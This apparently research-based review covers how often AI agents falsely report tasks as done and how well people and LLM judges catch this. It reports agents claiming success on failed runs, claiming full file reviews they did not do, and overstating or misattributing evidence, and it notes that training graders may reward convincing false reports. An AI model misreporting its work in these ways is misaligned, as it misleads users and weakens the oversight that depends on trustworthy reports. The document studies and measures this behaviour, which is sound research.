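Advani's best-known figure, 75.8 percent, is also a share of failures. It comes from AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks in which agents record their own status, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a written status. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all now old. The count includes only the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure. If the 3,120 excluded runs without a status all came from these designs and counted as failures, the share would drop to 29 percent. Calculating how often a reported "success" is true would also require the number of runs that succeeded.

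### Websites that misbehave

Web-browsing agents have done much worse under difficult conditions. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* describes 519 tasks on imitations of seven websites, including an email service and an online shop. Each agent attempted every task on a normal site and again with a deliberate fault added, such as a decoy product, a temporary error or a "Saved" message for a change the server never stored. A competent user could work around every fault. A program judged each run by the site's final data.

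| Agent's model | Tasks passed, normal sites | Tasks passed, altered sites | Runs declared finished that had failed, altered sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 45% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 35% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 32% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 28% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33% | 15% | 85% |

The last column is the share of "finished" reports that were false, or 1 minus the predictive value of "finished". The study calls this a false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of failures an agent reports as successes. For three agents that saw only screenshots, the figures ranged from 65 to 94 percent.

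The four Gemini and GPT agents in the table declared 99 to 100 percent of their runs on altered sites finished. If they did the same on normal sites, they would be wrong about as often as they failed there, which is 28 percent of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that the faults do not cause all of the false reports.

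Opus 4.7 declared only about 65 percent of its runs finished, and some of the others ran out of time. The published rates imply that it wrongly declared about half of its failed runs finished, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for nearly all of its failed runs. About the same share of each agent's declarations was still wrong, because Opus 4.7 passed fewer tasks.

These rates slightly overstate how often agents made outright false claims of success. An agent can declare a run finished without claiming that it went well, although the agents did have a separate action for reporting that a task was impossible. In 18 percent of failures by the six agents in the table, the agent had made every required change but had also altered something it should have left alone. People made mistakes on the altered sites too, failing 34 percent of first attempts and 25 percent of immediate second attempts on a subset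 of 140 tasks.

### Reviews that skip files

Smyth and colleagues checked whether agents did the work they described, regardless of its quality. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the 240 mathematical proofs mentioned earlier or the code of a payments service. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line products, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

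A program counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This test is lenient, since an agent could pass it by reading only a small part of each file. Claude Opus 4.8 then received the agent's report and the list of unread files, and classified the claims in the report.

In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent), the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. These groups made up 80 percent of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

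| Model | Runs that read every file | Misleading share of incomplete runs | Misleading share of all runs | Misleading share of reports that suggest a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% | 56% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% | 75% | 77% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% | 62% | 78% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 80% | 55% | 63% |

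The last column is calculated from the published counts and assumes that every run that read all the files also suggested a complete review. It reverses the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Sol misled its user about incomplete reviews more often, but its reports that suggested a complete review were more likely to be true, because it read every file more than twice as often as Grok did.

The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that had read from every file missed 32 percent of them, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77 percent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

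These rates describe long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They used only five tasks, so the results are better evidence of how much models vary on those tasks than of how often agents mislead people in general.

### Reports to real developers

The test runs above had simulated users or none. Yang and colleagues drew 435 work reports at random from recorded sessions in which software developers used coding agents on public projects. One researcher compared every claim in each report with the records of the work before it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 percent. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

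An agent can finish a task and still describe it inaccurately, so the 37 percent does not give the predictive value of "done". A rate per claim is more useful to a reader who treats each statement as a separate signal. The detector scores that Yang and colleagues published imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

To see what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers used a separate collection of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or had corrected after a developer challenged them. The shares for each type add up to more than 100 percent because some claims belong to several types.

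| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | "Done" after 225 tests passed, although the change had gone to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13% | "All clean", when the output the agent had kept showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | A definite cause for silent audio that no test had isolated |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | A fix "already on" a proposed change that had been accepted an hour before the fix existed |

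This collection includes only problems that developers noticed, which probably inflates the share of overstated success. Someone who restarts a program soon learns that it still crashes, but may never learn that the agent's explanation of the crash was wrong. False reports in the collection often accompany real work. In the largest group of overstated claims, 110 of them, the agent reported finishing a whole job after doing only part of it.

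### Finished work that goes unreported

Agents also fail to report tasks they have completed. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agent saw only camera images, got no message about whether an action had worked, and had to end with a report. A program scored whether the agent had reached the goal, and whether it had both reached the goal and reported this correctly.

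Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4 percent of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9 percent. But Doubao both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1 percent of tasks, compared with only 17.4 percent for InternVL. InternVL therefore failed to report more than half of its successes correctly, often because it kept going until it ran out of permitted steps. Unreported successes also lower the predictive value of an agent's success reports, because they reduce the number of true reports but not the number of false ones.

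An agent can succeed so rarely that its reports of success mean little, even if it is honest. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, and compared each agent's decision to stop with the verdict of a hidden program. Over 75 attempts per agent, success rates ranged from 2.7 percent to 73.3 percent, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. If the weakest agent had reported success on every attempt, 97 percent of its reports would have been false. The paper lists judging completion among the agents' main difficulties, along with aligning objects and keeping hold of them.

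### Finding false reports in the record of a run

Because an agent's own report can be unreliable, developers often have a second language model, known as a judge, assess the record of the run. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the customer-service runs, with five different sets of instructions. The test measured discrimination, the probability that a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64.

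The judges apparently took confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. They rated failed runs as much more complete when the last message claimed success than when it admitted failure. The best score came after Advani removed the closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not improve on that score.

Advani also trained simple classifiers to detect false success from counts of words and short phrases in the record. On tasks not in the training data, they reached a discrimination of about 0.83. Advani reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, the classifier finds 72 percent of false successes and the best judge finds 13 percent.

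That comparison is not quite fair. The published figures imply that about 7 percent of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. By flagging 10 percent of the latter, even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them. Hit and false-alarm rates do not depend on the mix:

| | False successes flagged | True successes flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
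| Classifier | 72% | about 5% |
| Best judge | 13% | about 8% |

The classifier still performs far better, but its rates correspond to a discrimination of about 0.94, which it reached only when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing. It would therefore find fewer false successes on new tasks. It also transferred badly from airline tasks to shop tasks, where discrimination fell below 0.70. Half of the runs it flagged were successes.

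On AppWorld, the classifier used only the sequence of the agent's actions. In failed runs where the agent claimed success, it tended to read data repeatedly, for example by listing payment transactions, without changing anything. When the agent admitted failure, it had often tried several times to place an order. The classifier's discrimination on unseen tasks was 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

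These two figures are less informative than they look, because every run in this test had failed. The classifier had to separate failures marked "success" from failures marked "fail", which a user could do by reading the status, and did not have to separate false successes from true ones. A judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would have scored 0.5, so a score of 0.54 does not show that judges are bad at detecting failure. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, which means it tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures. The action patterns are still a plausible warning sign, particularly when a task requires a change and the agent has made none.

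Judges did better in a later test. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the record of the work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 60 percent of the claims the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 79 percent of its flags were right. Their own tool, FaithDetector, uses the same model but splits the report into claims and checks each against the relevant records, guided by the types in the table above. It flagged 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its flags were right.

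Of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag, 97 percent were faithful, compared with about 80 percent of all claims. Its success may be due partly to the newer model and partly to the truth being easier to establish. Yang and colleagues defined a faithful claim by the same records that the detector read, whereas Advani's judges had to work out the state of a database that the transcript might not show. Yang and colleagues also warn that the detector may share the annotators' mistakes.

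Smyth and colleagues checked for unread files with a program that searches the record for text from each file, so the check requires no judgement about the record's wording. The harness already stores the data the program needs. The method works only for claims about actions that leave such a trace. It can show that an agent did not open a file, but it cannot show that the agent understood a file it opened.

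### What developers measure themselves

AI developers have begun to test models for false reports before release and describe the results in system cards, the documents published with a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

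Such categories show that developers regard the problem as real, but they are not enough to show how often "done" is true. Tang and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure does not give the proportion of reports that are false either, because it is a share of misaligned episodes, not of all reports.

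### Why agents report success falsely

One proposed cause is reinforcement learning, a part of training in which the model attempts tasks and behaviour that a grader scores highly becomes more likely. If the grader reads only the final answer, a convincing false report can score as well as real work, and an honest admission of failure may score worse. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which attributes its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues mention a similar case from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised the judges' scores but made the simulation no more accurate.

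Training could also produce false reports of success without any grader being fooled. If the training tasks were always easy enough to finish, the model would always have done the work and then reported it, so it would never have learned that only the work matters. It would report unfinished work as done only on longer or duller tasks. If graders are being fooled, they need to inspect the record of the work, but if the training tasks were too easy, developers need to add some that the model cannot finish.

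OpenAI has tried the second remedy by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In the file reviews, the GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, still misled the user in 94 percent of their incomplete runs. The training may still have had an effect, since nobody tested the same models without it, and skipping files in a feasible review differs from facing an impossible task. Smyth and colleagues did not test either account of the cause.

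The training explanation also suggests that false claims should be more common on hard tasks, where claiming success is much easier than achieving it. On AppWorld, the share of failures that agents reported as successes fell with difficulty, from 88 percent on the easiest tasks to 70 percent on the hardest. This is compatible with the explanation because agents fail more often at hard tasks, so they can still make more false reports per attempt.

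There is more direct evidence that agents infer success from partial checks. In 56 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent had treated a real but limited result as proof of something broader. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the main program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the developer that it should start normally. When the developer tried again, it still hung. An agent could make this kind of mistake even if its training never rewarded false claims.

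Other false reports arise because the agent never checked the evidence. In one browser task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return request, received a forged success message, and declared the run finished at its fifth step without looking at the order's status. The system prompt for the agents in the table above included an instruction to verify that a task was complete before reporting, but that instruction alone was not enough. Forged messages explain only part of the problem, since agents failed 70 percent of the runs with this kind of fault and 67 percent of all runs on altered sites.

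In the file reviews, agents reported 83 percent of the planted defects when their tools' output had included the full evidence, and 2 percent when it had not. Incomplete evidence therefore explains most of the missed defects, but not the false claim to have read everything, since the agent's own record showed which files it had opened.

Evidence can also be lost when an agent delegates to subagents, because the main agent may see only their summaries. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews in which they either required or forbade delegation. Requiring it made agents more likely to read every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, it made misleading reports more common for the Claude models. It did not significantly reduce them for the GPT models, whose rate was already close to 100 percent.

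Telling agents whether each action worked may not be enough to make their reports accurate either. When Chen and colleagues did this in the simulated houses, most agents reached the goal more often, but reports improved only for models whose reports already tended to match what they had achieved. Chen and colleagues caution that a false report does not reveal which internal process caused it.

Agents may report fewer false successes when someone else can see the result. In Advani's telephone-company setting, only 3 percent of failures ended in a false success, and the simulated customer could check the state of the phone directly. At the airline and the shop, only the agent could act on the database. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on a single setting with 15 false successes and the tasks differed in other ways too.

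## What do people do with an agent's report that the task is done?

People usually look at some of an agent's work before accepting it, but they miss many errors, including some in evidence they have opened. In the best-controlled study so far, reviewers accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, although judging the answers was their only job. It is less clear how carefully people check in ordinary work, or whether they treat an agent's next report differently after catching a false one.

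### Looking without seeing

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributed complacency and most automation bias to people withdrawing attention from an aid that seems dependable. If so, someone checking a task could look at the evidence without taking in what it shows.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found signs of this. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system described earlier. Fourteen students diagnosed faults alone, and 42 had an aid. They told the aided students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then named the wrong cause for the next. Eighteen of the 42 aided students ordered the wrong repair for that fault, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly.

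Incomplete checking explains fewer than half of these errors. Seven of the 18 students skipped a reading they needed, but the other 11 opened every reading that would have exposed the mistake. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it. Six had checked incompletely. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and could not clearly explain the decision to follow it. Manzey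 and colleagues call the more common pattern, opening the readings without taking them in, "looking-but-not-seeing".

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary evidence. The numbers are small, but they show a weakness in any data on how people use agents, because a log can record that a developer opened a changed file but not whether the developer took in its contents. Checking an agent may also be harder than checking the aid in the simulation, where the readings unambiguously contradicted the aid and the students had hours of training in interpreting them.

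### What reviewers look at

A person who returns to a finished task usually finds the agent's closing report and a trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, notes that in most products users check the work by reading through logs, screenshots, links or written explanations. Many of the more detailed tools are meant for developers debugging an agent.

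*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what people do with such material, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave three tasks at once to Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and could watch it, correct it or take over. The table shows how many of the finished attempts were still wrong when the participant was done.

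| Task | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one failure on the pizza task, the agent reported in its log that it had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, although the cart held only two. In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them went on to find the right answer.

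Four participants focused on the final answer more than the trace. Another four looked further only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. Three had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to investigate. One of them saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and trusted it anyway. These habits work well for errors that make an answer look odd, but they can miss plausible ones, such as an invented ticket price.

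People sometimes knowingly accept a flawed result. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six relevant recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results. Counting every accepted error as a failure to check therefore overstates the problem somewhat.

Comparing the agent's output with something else seems to matter more than how much of the output people read. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants judged whether an agent had completed tasks such as adding rows to a spreadsheet or posting messages to a team's chat, and the researchers sorted the review sessions by what people did.

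| What the reviewer did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the agent's workflow | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both | 4 of 8 |
| Also compared sources, for example the request with the output | 17 of 23 |

Some people in the last group reran a step of the workflow and compared the new result with the agent's output. People who looked only at the output did worse than chance, presumably because it looked finished. But participants chose their own way of checking, so those who compared sources may have been more careful or had easier tasks. The table therefore does not show that telling everyone to compare sources would raise their accuracy to 74 percent.

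People can also test work by using it. In one coding session that Yang and colleagues examined, the user returned with a new build of the program and reported the checkpoint that still failed. Rereading the report would have been much less useful for finding this kind of error than running the program.

Sometimes a glance at the result would be enough to catch a false report. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots, and found that 82 percent of Claude Code's failed attempts and 71 percent of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. A fresh judge, given only the last camera images the agents had received, recognised 70 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 percent of Codex's. A person might do about as well with the same images. The aquarium's prices are harder to check, because no screenshot shows that a number the agent used was missing from the website.

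### Which errors get through

In the first study, a wrong result could come from the agent's mistake, the participant's instructions or a failure to check. In the other two, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used finished runs. They asked participants to imagine they had requested the task and were returning to it, and to judge whether the answer was correct.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, accompanied by a list of the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. They recognised between 83 and 100 percent of the correct answers. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some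 of the difference between them.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. This is a poor test, because an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong number. The presence of supporting evidence also reassured people, and some believed they had checked everything when they had not opened all the screenshots.

The third study tested a new display that combined the checklist with links into the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the usual one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

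| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display did not help anyone catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the usual display. The gain in speed is uncertain too, because its confidence interval includes zero.

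The change in confidence may matter more. With the usual display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt was some sign of an error and could have led them to check again. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases. The interval for this change, 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, barely excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside requirements marked as completed caused the change. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark.

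Nine of the 12 participants checked parts of the work that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and some then missed errors elsewhere. A sum can be correct even if the agent added up the wrong prices. These reviewers verified the wrong thing, unlike the students who looked at the decisive reading without taking it in.

These reviews took about four minutes on average and caught 54 percent of the wrong answers, about the same share as the weak test in the earlier example, which caught half of all errors. Half of the answers were correct before review, compared with two-thirds (22 of 33) of those that participants accepted with the usual display. That is an improvement, but it leaves many errors after about four minutes of work per answer.

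Everyday reviewers may do worse than the participants, who knew that the researchers were testing their judgement. Several participants said they would not make the same effort for unimportant tasks, and one said it was easy to switch off mentally when using such systems. But people who review an agent's work on their own tasks know what they asked for and why, while the participants had to imagine this.

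### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied agent failures outside the laboratory. The researchers collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities concerned with AI agents and language models. They then used a language model to search for posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and it found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

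In 679 of these failures, or 10.3 percent, the agent had misdescribed its own actions. One user wrote that an agent had reported updating 15 files, one of which later turned out to be unchanged. Users complained more often about agents that kept running without making progress (15.4 percent) and agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 percent). The share for misdescription rises to 17.3 percent if it includes false statements about the agent's tools, its sources and the state of its surroundings.

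The 10.3 percent is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents' reports are false. People can post only about the false reports they discover, and they may not post about all of those. The search also missed about a third of the failures in a test sample, although nearly all of the failures it found were genuine.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents often, rather than estimating the frequency of failures from the posts. Each person read descriptions of about five of the 23 kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. How often a kind of failure appeared in the posts had almost no relation to how many people reported experiencing it (a correlation of 0.03). Asking people to recall failures was also unreliable, since only 36 of the 73 described a specific one when asked for an example before seeing any descriptions.

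The survey asked how easy each failure was to notice, not how long people had taken to notice it. Participants tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. Misdescribed actions were among those they rated both serious and hard to notice.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it. Mittal and colleagues attribute this difference to experience, but it could also come from how people were sorted into the two groups. Users who never found out that an agent had misled them would have answered that it had never happened to them. The experienced group therefore includes only people who noticed the failure, and their ratings probably make false reports look easier to catch than they are.

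In the survey, people who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing, on a five-point scale, to delegate similar tasks again than people who had not experienced one but thought it plausible. Real failures may be less alarming than imagined ones, especially for users who have learned to deal with them. But the survey included only people who still used agents, most of them about daily, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience.

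Use of agents seems to be growing despite such failures. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to Claude Code rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August 2025. This shows that people are delegating more, but not how they review the work. The increase would be reasonable if the agents had improved enough, but complacent if people had simply stopped checking the results.

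### Does one false report affect how people treat the next?

The second life-support experiment gives the clearest older evidence because only half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the early error followed it (20.4 percent), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5 percent). Having 20 rather than 5 correct diagnoses just before the final error made no detectable difference.

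An early error by the aid affected students' behaviour for longer than it affected their trust. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, an early error sharply reduced trust in the aid. Trust then recovered slowly as the aid kept being right. But these students went on opening 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for students who had not seen the aid fail. This 5-point gap seems too small to explain a fourfold difference in errors, so the early failure may also have made students pay more attention to the readings they opened, although the researchers did not test this directly.

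This experiment shows that people who discover a wrong diagnosis become harder to mislead with another. It does not show whether they would also doubt other kinds of output, and earlier evidence on this conflicts. Students in the experiments by Bahner and colleagues responded mainly to the kind of error they had met, while people monitoring several gauges often lost trust in all the aids after one failed.

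The evidence for agents is only suggestive. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, users described what they had changed after a failure. They more often mentioned checking the agent's output by hand after it had made a false statement or tried to cheat a test, and more often mentioned restricting its permissions after it had overstepped its authority. This suggests that people respond to the particular kind of failure, but the changes were self-reported, and nobody recorded whether users made them.

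Some users do generalise from one kind of failure to another, and come to doubt an agent's reports after it oversteps its instructions. One survey participant found that an agent had made changes beyond what it was asked to do. The participant discarded the work and later made a habit of reviewing every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. The participant called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, so people can check more without using an agent less.

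As with the gauges, how far users should extend their distrust depends on whether the failures share a cause. An agent that reported tests it never ran may also have invented other claims, while one that misread an ambiguous error message may still list its changed files correctly. Users seldom know the cause, so it would be sensible to check a few claims of other kinds to see whether they are wrong too.

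### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how often an agent's reports are false and measured how people check later reports. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave every participant the same mixture of correct and wrong answers, so their results cannot show how people adapt when an agent's reports are false more or less often.

Researchers could combine the comparisons outlined earlier in one experiment, using agents that fail equally often but admit different shares of their failures, and showing participants different kinds of false claim. Some participants should learn immediately that a report was false, some after several more tasks and some never, because people may accept other reports from the same agent before they find out. Participants should also have a second task, since reviewers with nothing else to do will probably check more than busy ones.

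The researchers would have to measure attention as well as clicks. They could copy the life-support experiment by stopping participants immediately after a decision and asking what the evidence showed. A simulated agent would let them choose where each error appears. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes such a set-up, in which users watch a simulated agent fill a shopping cart, edit an image or cook in a video game, and look for errors at set checkpoints. To study completion reports, the researchers would have to place the check after the agent had finished.

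The experiment would need more people than any of the studies of agents described here. If each participant faced one decisive false report, researchers would need about 67 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the life-support experiment, between 20.4 and 4.5 percent. The effect on a different kind of claim might well be smaller. If the share of people who accepted a false explanation fell only from 20 to 12 percent, researchers would need about 330 people in each group. Recording how each person checks many reports would reduce these numbers, but only if the experiment lasted long enough for people to settle into a habit.

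## What helps people depend on an agent to the right degree?

The best-supported remedy for language-model agents is to show people the relevant facts from an independent record when they have to decide. Telling people how often a system errs, or how certain it is of each output, has helped in some alarm experiments but not in others. Extra evidence from the agent's own account can make people surer of a wrong answer without helping them catch the error.

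### Telling users the error rate

People learn error rates slowly from experience, so a designer could tell them how reliable the system is. This seems to work best when the figure given is the predictive value.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people depended on an aid that helped them tell friends from enemies. According to Schuler, the aid was always right when it identified a friend, but a target it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. People who knew the aid's predictive value depended on it more appropriately than those who did not.

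Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants in a simulated flight the hit rate of an aid that monitored the aircraft's systems. These participants did no better than people in an earlier study who had received no information. Comparing two separate studies is weak evidence, but the hit rate was also a poor choice, because users can't judge how far to believe an alert without also knowing the false-alarm rate and the base rate.

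Few people can combine these figures. In a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, which Schuler reviews, 48 physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. They were right in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given counts of patients.

Schuler compared the possible figures directly by re-analysing an experiment that Du and colleagues published in 2020. Sixty students did the drone task described earlier, with one aid that was right 74 percent of the time and another that was right 90 percent. The table shows how they behaved in the second half of the trials with the weaker aid. That aid was right 54 percent of the time when it gave an alert and 92 percent of the time when it stayed silent.

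| What the students knew | Silences accepted unchecked | Alerts accepted unchecked | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 49% | 30% | 265 |
| Predictive values | 85% | 17% | 278 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 36% | 31% | 256 |

Students who knew the predictive values treated silences and alerts very differently, as they should have. The single figure of 74 percent does not show that difference. But every group had some information, so the experiment could not show whether disclosure is better than saying nothing.

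In Schuler's experiment, 78 students used an aid that was right 67 percent of the time when it gave an alert and 75 percent of the time when it didn't. One group received no information, another received these predictive values as percentages, and the third received them as counts. The groups' total scores did not differ significantly. In the last quarter, they averaged 276, 280 and 284 points.

The group with counts seemed to adjust faster. It accepted 48 percent of silences unchecked in the first quarter, compared with 28 percent for the group without information, but by the last quarter the gap had narrowed to 54 against 42 percent. Schuler reports that significantly more students in the group with counts followed almost every silence, but the published statistic matches a calculation that counts each student four times, once per quarter. In the last quarter alone, 10 of 26 students with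 counts followed almost every silence, compared with 5 and 4 in the other groups, a difference that chance could explain (*p* is about 0.12).

These students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so even the uninformed group could work out the aid's error rates. Users of an agent often lack that feedback, so telling them its error rates may help them more.

Telling people how reliable an agent is may also do more harm if the figure is wrong. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) misinformed people about the reliability of an aid that was right 75 percent of the time, and Schuler reports that this did not change their compliance or reliance over two or four days of use. *When Should Users Check?* cites other work in which overly positive descriptions led people to overuse a system even when this harmed their results. In the first study, days of practice may have corrected people's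 false beliefs about the aid.

Users need to know how often an agent's "done" reports are true for their own kind of task, which a benchmark score does not provide. *When Should Users Check?* proposes a way to adapt such scores, although it applies the method to an agent's individual steps. The system treats the benchmark result as a small number of past attempts and adds each new success or failure to the count, so it works only if somebody discovers the failures. If a score of 90 percent counts as 9 successes and 1 failure, and the agent then fails at 4 of the user's first 10 tasks, the estimate becomes 15 out of 20, or 75 percent.

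### Marking how certain each output is

A single reliability rate for all outputs does not show which ones to check. A likelihood alarm helps with this because it signals more than one level of certainty, such as red for a probable problem and amber for a possible one.

In the first section's example, a device gave 56 alerts, of which 32 were right (57 percent). Suppose it could divide them into two levels: 24 red alerts, of which 20 are right (83 percent), and 32 amber alerts, of which 12 are right (38 percent). If checking is worthwhile for alerts that are right between 25 and 75 percent of the time, a user of the original device should check all 56. With two levels, the user can act on the red alerts immediately and check only the 32 amber ones.

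Sorkin and colleagues compared two-level and four-level alarms in 1988. Six students tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring a row of numbers, over roughly 8,000 trials. The four-level alarm was better, but only when the tracking was difficult.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found a broader benefit. People trusted a likelihood alarm more than a simple one, complied with it more, and did better at both of their tasks. When they could also check the evidence, their decisions improved with either alarm, but checking harmed their other work only with the simple alarm, presumably because those with the likelihood alarm saved their checks for uncertain alerts. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, also describe earlier research as favourable to three-level alarms, but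 this is not independent support because Wiczorek and Manzey ran the experiment just described.

Other results suggest that graded alarms do not make people better at judging the evidence. In a radar task that Schuler reviews, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) found that a likelihood display changed where people looked and how readily they reported a submarine, but not how well they could tell submarines from other objects. Bartlett's participants, who had only one task, did about as well with a plain yes or no as with a graded judgement. So graded alarms seem to help mainly by directing the attention of busy people.

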